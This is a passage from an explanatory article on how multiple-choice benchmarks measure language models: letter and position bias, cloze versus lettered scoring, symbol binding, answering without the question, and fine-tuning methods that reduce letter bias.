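In the first row the model's beliefs favour carbon dioxide by 18 to 1, so the prior's factor of 1.5 makes almost no difference. In the third row they favour it by only 1.2 to 1, and the same prior produces a wrong answer. In the last row the model's beliefs favour no answer, so if it always outputs its most probable letter, it will answer A to every such question, even though the prior is only mildly uneven. A small prior can therefore produce a large gap in the answer-moving test.

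The effect on a whole exam depends on how many questions leave the model in this state. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers and picks A for the other 40%. On a balanced key it scores 70%, the same as if it spread its guesses evenly across the letters. It scores 100% if every answer is A and 60% if every answer is B, a gap of 40 points. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 90% on a balanced key is guessing on about 13% of the questions, so its gap is at most about 13 points.

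Higher accuracy therefore limits how large the bias can be, but models differ widely within that limit. In the answer-moving test by Alzahrani and colleagues, Phi-2 had an accuracy of 54% and a gap of 6 points, while Yi-34B had an accuracy of 73% and a gap of 12 points. Llama-2-70B and its chat version had similar accuracies (65% and 61%), but their gaps were 13 and 33 points. The chat version was trained further for conversation, so further training can apparently affect the bias more than accuracy does.

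### Choosing with nothing to go on

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured preferences using a null prompt with no content. It instructs the model to choose one option from a list of randomly generated letters. They sent it about 1,000 times to each of eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, and recorded the position of the chosen option. Because the letters are random, any preference for particular letters should average out, leaving mainly position bias.

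With four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first position most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. A model's preference can change with the number of options. With five, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from the first position to the later ones.

Some of the preferences were extreme. Jeong and colleagues calculate a "lucky-rate", the chance of hitting the correct answer by place alone. If the model picks place i with probability pᵢ and the tester puts the answer there with probability qᵢ, then:

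> lucky-rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄

When the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, each position's share of them, qᵢ, is one quarter. The lucky-rate, the chance of picking the correct answer through position preference alone, is then 25% whatever the model prefers. SCOPE makes qᵢ proportional to 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the model's choices that go to position i, so more correct answers go in the positions the model seldom picks. The lucky-rate then equals 4 divided by the sum of the four values 1/pᵢ, and it can't be lower than the smallest pᵢ. SCOPE reports a lucky-rate of 20.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 0.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each of those last two models picked at least one position no more than 0.4% of the time.

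The effect was far smaller on real questions. When the correct answer to each of 500 MMLU questions was moved to the position the model chose least often on that exam, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 3.3 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.0 and Llama 3 8B 6.1. Claude 3 Haiku lost much more, dropping from 67.0% to 53.3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash answers about 85% of these questions correctly, so its strong preference seldom determines its answer. The null prompt shows what a model does when it has no information, which is a poor guide to how much its exam score depends on the order of the options.

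Another result in *SCOPE* is hard to accept. With the labels removed and the options shuffled, four models scored between 23% and 26%, which Jeong and colleagues interpret as their true level of knowledge. Either change alone had lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score by at most 3 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85% to 25.5% with both changes, and it seems more likely that the grading misidentified which options the model had picked.

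### Is the bias still there in recent models?

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran the answer-moving test on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams, swapping the correct answer with the option in the target position. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D, so they were biased against D, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that Llama-30B favoured A. Lelièvre and colleagues note that their test can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Each model's ordinary score was very close to the average of its four rearranged runs. A biased model can still get a fair overall score when the correct answers are spread roughly evenly across the letters.

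Small samples can exaggerate a model's preference for a letter. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific literature that chose D 22 times in 50, about twice as often as expected from a balanced key. But the system was 84% accurate, so it gave only eight wrong answers. At least 14 of the 22 Ds were therefore correct, which means the key itself leaned towards D. As a remedy, the developers asked each question with the texts in three different orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only because two answers changed.

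A much larger measurement comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, who ran the answer-moving test on all of MMLU. Their models range from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and also include OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These are the differences between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points:

| Model | Letter only, no examples | Letter only, five examples | Reasoning first, no examples |
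|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias, which is roughly true over the whole range, but the decline is far from steady. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 13.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. However, when the models had to answer with a letter straight away, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times that of the smaller and older DeepSeek-V3.2.

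Reasoning before answering reduces the gap more consistently. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step" and the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a letter, no model in the table had a gap above 5.1 points. In every model except GPT-5.2, the gap was smaller than with five examples and a direct answer, although DeepSeek-V3.2 had an even smaller gap with no examples and no reasoning. Reasoning probably helps because a model that has already written "carbon dioxide" only needs to look up its letter, as with training targets that put the text first. The same instruction helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much less in 2023, lowering its RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5.

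Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 in thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The bias shrank further in V3.2, while V4 already had little. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to the bias, which may well be correct, but the evidence comes from two models by one developer.

The good result in English does not always carry over to other languages. When the models answered 1,425 questions in each of four other languages, again reasoning first, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all four languages.

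Letter training normally uses the direct format, in which the model produces the letter first. Most of these models, including some very large ones, still had gaps of several points in that format. A model therefore often already prefers certain letters or positions before it is fine-tuned on letters, and the fine-tuning may reduce that preference, leave it unchanged or replace it with another.

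## Which test format shows what a model knows, lettered or cloze?

Selection bias is only one reason a lettered score can misrepresent what a model knows. In the lettered format, the tester shows the model all the options and takes the most probable letter as its answer. In the cloze format, the tester hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer text after the question. This removes letter bias but introduces other errors. None of the models discussed here was deliberately trained on the tested questions, so both formats measure the same knowledge. Even so, the scores can differ by more than 30 points, and which format scores higher depends on the model and the kind of question.

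### Cloze scoring step by step

The tester runs the model once for each option, with that option's text placed after the question, and records that text's log-probability. In *OLMES* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues propose a standard way of testing language models and list four scores that testers have used to rank the options:

> raw score = log p(a | q)
>
> score per token = log p(a | q) / number of tokens in a
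>
> score per character = log p(a | q) / number of characters in a
>
> prior-corrected score = log [p(a | q) / p(a | "Answer:")]

Here q is the question and a is the answer text. Dividing by the number of tokens or characters compensates for length. The prior-corrected score measures how much more probable the answer text is after the question than after the bare word "Answer:", so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

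The choice of score can change the model's answer. Take a model that knows less about plants than the one in the earlier examples, and suppose that it gives these probabilities after the gas question:

| Answer text | Probability after the question | Raw score | Per token | Per character | Probability after "Answer:" | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.230 | 0.0020 | 4.61 |
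| carbon dioxide | 0.12 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.141 | 0.0004 | 5.70 |
| nitrogen | 0.04 | −3.22 | −3.22 | −0.358 | 0.0010 | 3.69 |
| hydrogen | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −0.435 | 0.0010 | 3.00 |

"Carbon dioxide" is two tokens here, and each of the other gases is one. The character counts include the space before the answer, as Gu and colleagues recommend. The answer with the highest score in each column is the one selected, which is oxygen under the raw score and carbon dioxide under the other three.

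The per-token result depends on how the model's vocabulary splits words. If it split "oxygen" into two tokens and the word's total probability stayed the same, oxygen's per-token score would become −0.80 and oxygen would win again. The corrections can also make a right answer wrong. If the question had asked which gas plants give off and the model had produced the same numbers, the raw score would have correctly picked oxygen, and all three corrections would have changed the answer to carbon dioxide.

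No single correction is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues tried all four scores with 15 models on ten benchmarks. The score per character was best for every model on HellaSwag, the scene-completion benchmark, while the prior-corrected score was best for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, dividing by characters helped some models because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

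Gu and colleagues chose one scoring method for each benchmark, partly by checking which gave the highest accuracy. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid underrating models, but it assumes that the higher accuracy better reflects what a model knows.

### When a fact has several wordings

A model can split its probability for one answer among several phrasings, only one of which the exam lists. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose among a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which takes probability away from "whirlpool bath".

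The same can happen with the gas question. Suppose the model above also gives "CO2" a probability of 0.30. With the 0.12 for "carbon dioxide", the model puts 0.42 on the right gas and only 0.20 on oxygen. Oxygen still has the highest raw score, because "CO2" isn't an option and its 0.30 isn't counted.

Dividing by the prior helps if the model prefers "CO2" to "carbon dioxide" in general, because "carbon dioxide" then has a low prior too. It helps less if something in this particular question makes "CO2" more likely. Holtzman and colleagues estimate the prior with a short phrase suited to the benchmark, such as "the answer is:", in place of a single generic word. These are their accuracies in per cent for the largest version of GPT-3, without example questions:

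| Benchmark | Prior alone, question removed | Raw | Per token | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC, easier part | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The prior-only scores help explain the rest of the table. On OpenBookQA, picking the most common-sounding option is right only 10.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The correct answers there tend to be phrases to which the model assigns low probability, so correcting for the prior raises the score a lot.

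On HellaSwag, by contrast, correcting for the prior lowers the score from 77.2% to 53.5%. The model gets 43.5% right without reading the scene because many of the false endings are odd in themselves, and the correction removes that clue. A tester who wants to know whether the model understood the scene might still prefer the corrected score, which is a reason to doubt that the highest score is always the most accurate.

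Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings altogether. They used COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects, in which a model might have to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed each item, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so its wording can't favour either.

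In this example the reversal worked as intended. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the ordinary log-probability from about −16 to −20, but the reversed one stayed at about −12. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason raw scores are low. Their results on the whole benchmark support this less clearly. With the reversal, raw accuracy rose in four of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed sentences are often less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

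No correction helps when a question depends on its list of options. This happens with options like "none of the above" and "all of the above", and also with questions that have many good answers. For example, if the question is "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" and the options are coal, oil, solar and natural gas, a model that isn't shown the list could reasonably put most of its probability on wind.

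### What the lettered format requires

Showing the options solves these problems, but the model then needs symbol binding. Robinson and colleagues measure it by asking a question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). They record which answer text the model chooses each time and calculate the share of orders in which it chose its most frequent answer.

This measure ignores whether the answer is right, so a model that always chose carbon dioxide would score 100%, as would one that always chose oxygen. A model that always chose A would score 25%, since each gas is labeled A in six of the 24 orders. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and a small version of InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions) scored close to 25%. The large InstructGPT and Codex (GPT-3 trained further on computer code) scored about twice as high as GPT-3 itself.

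Robinson and colleagues then compared the two formats, with five example questions in the prompt. The cloze column gives the best result from three ways of scoring:

| Model | OpenBookQA, cloze | OpenBookQA, lettered | StoryCloze, cloze | StoryCloze, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 97.4 |

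The task in StoryCloze is to choose the right ending to a short story. GPT-3 does better with the cloze format on both benchmarks, while the two models with good symbol binding do much better with letters. Codex scores higher with letters than with cloze on 16 of 20 benchmarks.

InstructGPT's further training raised its lettered score on OpenBookQA by 36 points but its cloze score by only 1. If that training had mainly added facts about science, both scores would probably have risen substantially. It seems more likely that GPT-3 already had most of the facts but couldn't use them in the lettered format. Some of the gain could also come from a better ability to compare options, which the cloze format doesn't use.

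### Weak models, strong models and kinds of question

The same change can happen during a model's initial training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model, at many points along the way. Its cloze score on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, rose from early on. Its lettered score stayed at chance level until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

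The pattern was similar across finished models. On the harder part of ARC, the school science benchmark, the eight weakest of the 15 models were close to guessing with letters but scored above chance in the cloze format. Llama3-70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Testing only with letters would therefore show no difference among the weak models, and testing only with cloze scoring would greatly underrate the strongest. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, written by the organisers of a competition on testing models early in their training, reports the same problem with letters. A cloze version of MMLU produced informative learning curves, but the lettered version did not.

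Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better result. That is a reasonable way to compare models of very different strength, though it doubles the work and may compare scores from different formats. Omitting the format from a report is worse. One public leaderboard gave Llama3-8B 60.2% on the harder part of ARC, while Meta reported 78.6%. Both put 25 examples in the prompt, and the scores differed because the leaderboard used cloze scoring and Meta used letters.

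The kind of question matters as well. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families without example questions. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Lettered | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier part | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| ARC, harder part | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
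| MMLU | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |

Lettered scoring does better on the five benchmarks of ordinary exam questions, where many questions ask "Which of the following...?" Cloze scoring does better on HellaSwag, on PIQA (which asks how to do everyday physical tasks) and on WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank benchmark. Lee and colleagues suggest that models are good at judging how a passage continues because their initial training consists of doing that.

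Part of the gap on the exam questions comes from the scoring. Lee and colleagues used the score per token throughout, but Gu and colleagues found that prior correction worked best for every model on OpenBookQA and for most models on CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC. Prior correction added 14 points for the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA. A gain of that size would remove about half of the 29.6-point gap there, though newer models may benefit less.

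The gap on HellaSwag also varies. Gu and colleagues put five carefully chosen examples in the prompt and found that the stronger models did about as well with letters as with cloze scoring. When Lee and colleagues added examples, the weaker format for each kind of task gained the most, but it often still scored lower even with ten. A lettered HellaSwag score of 34.4% therefore reflects the models' unfamiliarity with the format more than their sense of how scenes continue.

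Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question, and its choices raised accuracy more reliably than rules written by people. They say the classifier receives the answer's index along with the question and the options. If that index marks the correct option, the classifier could learn to choose the format in which models tend to get that answer right. The higher accuracy would then be weak evidence that the method reveals more knowledge.

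### Does teaching the format reveal knowledge or add skill?

Another way to test a weak model is to teach it the lettered format first. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small open model that had been trained on a trillion tokens. They trained it for 1,000 steps on 32,000 multiple-choice examples, with only the answer letter as the target. Half the examples came from SciQ, a science benchmark with a supporting passage for each question, and half from SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag.

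The model could often identify the right text but not its letter. In the colour test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the prompt states the answer. When Bunn and colleagues compared the probabilities of the colour words on this test, the model chose the right colour 97% of the time. When it had to pick one of four letters, it was right 31% of the time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy with letters rose to 100%.

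The first three columns of scores below come from Bunn and colleagues, whose cloze scores are raw, without any correction. The last column has the cloze scores that Gu and colleagues report for OLMo-1B, with a suitable correction for each benchmark and five examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Lettered, before fine-tuning | Raw cloze, before fine-tuning | Lettered, after fine-tuning | Corrected cloze with five examples |
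|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier part | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 62.2 |
| HellaSwag | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 47.6 |
| PIQA | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| SocialIQA | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 51.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the lettered scores are close to guessing. Fine-tuning lifts them above the raw cloze scores on every benchmark except PIQA, and Bunn and colleagues conclude that standard methods underestimate what the model knows. That is true of the two methods they compared, but Gu and colleagues' scores, in the last column, are higher still on every benchmark except SocialIQA. The comparison is rough, because the question samples differ and Gu and colleagues may have tested a later version of the model. But it suggests that a well-chosen cloze score, without any fine-tuning, can show at least as much of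 what a small model knows as a lettered score does after fine-tuning.

It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuning reveals knowledge or adds skill. It must reveal some knowledge, since 16,000 SWAG examples about everyday scenes are unlikely to teach much school science. Bunn and colleagues also gave the same fine-tuning to ten versions of the model, saved at regular intervals during its initial training. On the easier part of ARC and on SocialIQA, the lettered score after fine-tuning rose steadily from one version to the next. Because the fine-tuning was the same each time, the rise must come from the initial training. Later versions may have known more, or they may have learned more from the same examples.

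Other results suggest that the fine-tuning added more than the format. A model trained only on SciQ got perfect scores on the colour test with two and four options, but only 33.5% on HellaSwag. A model trained only on SWAG scored 52.8% on HellaSwag, despite getting only 67% on the colour test with four options. Better symbol binding can't explain its higher HellaSwag score, so it must have gained something else. It may have learned what makes an ending sensible, or picked up clues that separate true endings from false ones in both SWAG and HellaSwag.

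Accuracy also kept rising as Bunn and colleagues increased the number of SWAG examples from 10 to 50,000. That would be surprising if the model only had to learn to answer with a letter, though a model trained on SWAG alone may learn symbol binding slowly.

A cleaner way to separate format from knowledge is to leave the model's weights unchanged. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a method that trains only ten small vectors, which steer the model towards the right format, for about 80 steps. For a model with 7 billion weights, the vectors contain about 0.0006% as many values. Erkan says this teaches the format without changing the model's knowledge, and the vectors can indeed hold very few new facts. But the training examples come from the same benchmark as the test, so the vectors could still learn to favour a certain style of answer.

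### Answering without the question

Even a model with perfect symbol binding can get a lettered question right for the wrong reason. In the gas question, carbon dioxide is the only compound among the four options, so a model could answer correctly by picking the odd one out, without knowing anything about plants.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC with the questions removed, leaving only the lettered options. The prompts included five to 25 examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than always choosing the most common letter would give. The largest gain was 33 points. Llama-2-70B chose the right HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the scene. People wrote HellaSwag's true endings and a model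 wrote the false ones, so many of the false ones may be recognizable by their style.

The models might have seen the tests before. To check this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct text beside all four letters. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering the item. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly, so there was no sign that the models had memorised the items in their original order. The check could have missed a model that had memorised the answer texts.

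Another possibility is that some options look true on their own. Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, again without the question, and asked whether it was correct. They converted the results into a score comparable with an ordinary exam score. For example, a model that accepts carbon dioxide and oxygen but rejects the other two gases gets half a point, because it would have to guess between the two it accepted. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they were given all four options together, which suggests that they compare the options.

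A model that sees only the answer options may also work out what the question was. When Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it, accuracy was about as high as with the options alone. The researchers examined 43 ARC items for which Llama-2-70B had chosen the right answer and had guessed a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the original. Inferring the question takes knowledge, though of a kind the exam's author didn't intend to test.

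A model that scores well without the question may still use the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, models did better with the question and one option at a time than with all the options and no question, so the question clearly matters there. But high accuracy without the question means that 25% is too low a baseline for some lettered tests. If a model can get 58.5% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, a score of 60% with the scenes included would be poor evidence that it understands them. Studies still find misleadingly high accuracy with the question partly or wholly removed, including 2026 work by Cho and colleagues that Lee and colleagues cite.

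GPT-3's 43.5% on HellaSwag from the prior alone shows that clues in the wording affect cloze scores too.

### When the first letter is not the answer

For models trained for conversation, a lettered test can also record a different answer from the one the model would write. The tester usually records whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's first token, but the reply may be much more likely to start with another word. For example, a model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.98, A 0.006 and B 0.004. The tester would record A, even if the model, left to continue, would write "Sure! The answer is (B) carbon dioxide."

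In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two readings on MMLU for four models. They prompted the models to give only a single letter. A fine-tuned language model then identified the option chosen in each written reply, and it was right more than 99% of the time on a hand-labelled sample.

| Model | Cases in which the readings disagree | Accuracy from the first token | Accuracy from the written answer |
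|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma scores barely better than guessing when the tester reads its first token, but about as well as Mistral when the tester reads its written answer. This is partly because Gemma usually begins with the word "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models with a space, rather than the answer letter. Wang and colleagues tried reading the letter from a later token, where it normally appears. This made the answers slightly more stable when they changed the wording or order of the question, but still less stable than the written answers.

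*My Answer is C* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the mismatch matters most for sensitive questions, which a model may refuse to answer. The first token still yields a letter, so the test records an opinion that is not in the model's written answer. Neither paper compares written answers with cloze scores, so cloze scoring may misrepresent these models too.

It is now common to test conversational models by reading the answers they write. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring only for models without instruction training, and divides the log-probability by the answer's length in bytes. All other models see the options and write up to 2,048 tokens, and a program extracts the answer. The developers recommend this written format for most purposes, partly because cloze questions can be hard for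 a model that is given no examples. Reading the written answer fixes the mismatch, but the model still sees the options and can use any clues in them.

The mismatch also affects how to measure the benefit of letter training. A model fine-tuned on letters learns to begin with one, so its first token and its written answer will mostly agree. If the tester reads first tokens before and after training, a model like Gemma could gain up to 20 points by no longer starting its reply with "Answer:", even if it learned no new facts. A fair comparison would use the written answer for the model before letter training, or a cloze score if that model has had no instruction training.

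## Does fine-tuning on letters remove letter bias?

Fine-tuning on letters does not always remove letter bias. Xue and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, for three passes through nearly 100,000 MMLU training questions. Both models still scored much higher when the correct answer was under some letters than under others. Letter training could be expected to correct a model that answers A too often, because it lowers A's probability on every question where another letter is correct.

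The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One copy of each model learned to output only the letter, and another the letter followed by the answer text. The experimenters repeated this with 8,971 training questions from CommonsenseQA. They scored only the letter in every test, and they trained no copy on answer text alone. The results can therefore show whether adding the text to the letter reduces bias, but not whether training on the text alone would avoid it.

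### Measuring bias and agreement

The bias score comes from the answer-moving test, which puts every correct answer under A, then B, C and D. With four options it is:

> bias score = (|a_A − a₀| + |a_B − a₀| + |a_C − a₀| + |a_D − a₀|) / 4

Here a₀ is the accuracy with the options in their original order, and a_A is the accuracy when every correct answer is under A. The letter-trained Llama-2-7B scored 54.6% in the original order, and 65.7%, 45.6%, 58.4% and 47.8% with the correct answers all under A, B, C and D respectively. These four scores differ from the original-order score by 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, an average of 7.7.

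The other measure, agreement, is the share of the 24 option orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer text. Robinson and colleagues used it to measure symbol binding. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a model chose one option in 11 orders, another in eight and a third in five, so its agreement was 11/24, or 46%. Agreement falls whenever the order changes the answer, but the bias score rises only if those changes favour the same letters across the whole exam.

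These are the results on MMLU's 14,042 test questions. The last two rows are further methods that the same team devised to reduce the bias:

| Training | Bias, 7B | Bias, 13B | Agreement, 7B | Agreement, 13B | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 3.8 | 78.9% | 80.5% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Letter plus text | 4.7 | 5.6 | 80.5% | 79.8% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Letter plus text, reweighted | 3.0 | 3.1 | 79.8% | 80.9% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
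| Letter plus text, negative examples | 2.7 | 3.0 | 80.8% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% |

Adding the answer text lowered letter bias in the 7B model and raised it in the 13B model. Accuracy varied by only 1.2 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 13B. Worst-case accuracy, measured with the correct answers under the least favourable letter, improved more. The 7B model scored 45.6% on this measure after letter training and 49.5% after training with negative examples.

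On CommonsenseQA, the four methods, in the same order, had bias scores of 1.3, 2.0, 2.4 and 1.3 for the 7B model, so none of the additions improved on the first method. For the 13B model, the scores fell from 2.8 to 2.6, 1.9 and 0.9. With only 1,221 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The published comparison has no row for the models before training, so these figures don't show what fine-tuning did to the bias the models already had. For Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning, Alzahrani and colleagues measured an RStd (the standard deviation of the recalls for the four letters) of 8.5 points. The standard deviation of the four answer-moving accuracies should be close to RStd if the exam assigns letters roughly at random. For the letter-trained model, that standard deviation is 8.1 points. The prompts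 differed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but they give no sign that letter training removed the bias.

### Why the letter loss tolerates a preference

The letter loss depends on the probability of the correct letter, while a test usually counts only the most probable letter. Suppose a model cannot tell which answer to the gas question is correct and gives A 0.26, B and C 0.25 each, and D 0.24. Over many such questions with a balanced answer key, its average loss is 0.0004 nats higher than that of a model that gives every letter 0.25. Removing this preference would therefore barely reduce the loss, although even a small preference can cause a large gap in the answer-moving test.

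Fine-tuning would remove letter bias completely if it taught the model every answer. These models still got 40% to 46% of the MMLU test questions wrong, so a small preference for certain letters could decide the answer on many questions.

### Giving the letter more weight

In letter-plus-text training, a long answer text dilutes the letter's share of the loss. Xue and colleagues argue that models rely mainly on the letter, with the text in a supporting role, and they therefore added a term for the letter alone:

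> reweighted loss = letter-plus-text loss + 0.1 × (1 − p)² × (−log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct letter. The factor (1 − p)² comes from focal loss, a formula first developed for finding objects in images. This factor makes the extra term tiny when p is already high.

If the model assigns B a probability of 0.35 in the target "B: carbon dioxide", the letter contributes 0.26 nats to the averaged loss. The extra term adds 0.1 × 0.65² × 1.05, or 0.04, a modest increase. If the answer text had 20 tokens instead of two, the letter would contribute only 0.05 to the average, and the extra term would nearly double that. If the probability of B were 0.95, the extra term would be practically zero. The method therefore mostly affects questions that have long answers and that the model is unsure about.

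The reweighted loss had the lowest bias score of the three methods in both models. It gives the letter more weight than letter-plus-text training does, but less than letter training, which gives the letter all the weight. More weight on the letter therefore did not consistently reduce bias. An intermediate weight may work best, or the differences may partly reflect chance in the training runs, since the tables give one figure for each method and no spread over repeated runs.

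### Adding wrong pairings

The fourth method, which its developers call Point-wise Intelligent Feedback, also shows the model something it should not write. For each training question, a program takes the text of a wrong option and puts a randomly chosen letter in front of it. The gas question has 12 such negative examples:

- Three are real options from the list, such as "A: oxygen". Lowering their probability teaches the model not to choose them.
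- Six have a wrong letter and a text that doesn't belong to it, such as "D: oxygen". They can teach the model which text goes with which letter.
- Three start with the correct letter, such as "B: oxygen". They can also teach the pairing, but they lower the probability of B, which the ordinary loss is raising.

The correct target keeps its ordinary letter-plus-text loss. For the negative example, the method adds a penalty:

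> penalty = max(0, average log-probability per token − log λ)

The limit λ is a small probability. Xue and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. Take "D: oxygen" and suppose the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.99 and 0.02. The average log-probability is −2.07. With λ at 0.01, whose logarithm is −4.61, the penalty is 2.53 nats, and training makes the sequence less probable. Once the average falls to −4.61 the penalty is zero, so training stops pushing. (The paper also prints a version of this formula with the sign reversed, but its general formula matches the description.)

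This method gave the lowest MMLU bias in both models, but it was applied as a second round of training to models already trained with the reweighted loss, so they had more training than the others. When the same method started from the original Llama-2-7B, the bias was 7.9 and the accuracy 52.8%, and neither was better than with letter training. A fair comparison would be with the reweighted model after a second round without negative examples.

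Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, retested the method on three newer models. (This is a different team from the one that devised the PriDe correction.) They measured agreement over all 24 orders, as before:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Qwen3-32B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
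| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.0%, 49.7% | 48.2%, 68.7% | 59.9%, 72.8% |
| ARC, harder part | 82.5%, 83.0% | 94.7%, 95.4% | 97.2%, 97.6% |
| TinyMMLU (a small sample of MMLU) | 68.9%, 69.1% | 79.6%, 81.4% | 86.0%, 92.0% |

Agreement rose in all nine cases. The gains were by far the largest on GPQA, where model confidence is lowest. Agreement barely rose for Llama-3.1-8B on the other two benchmarks.

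### Shuffled copies do about as well

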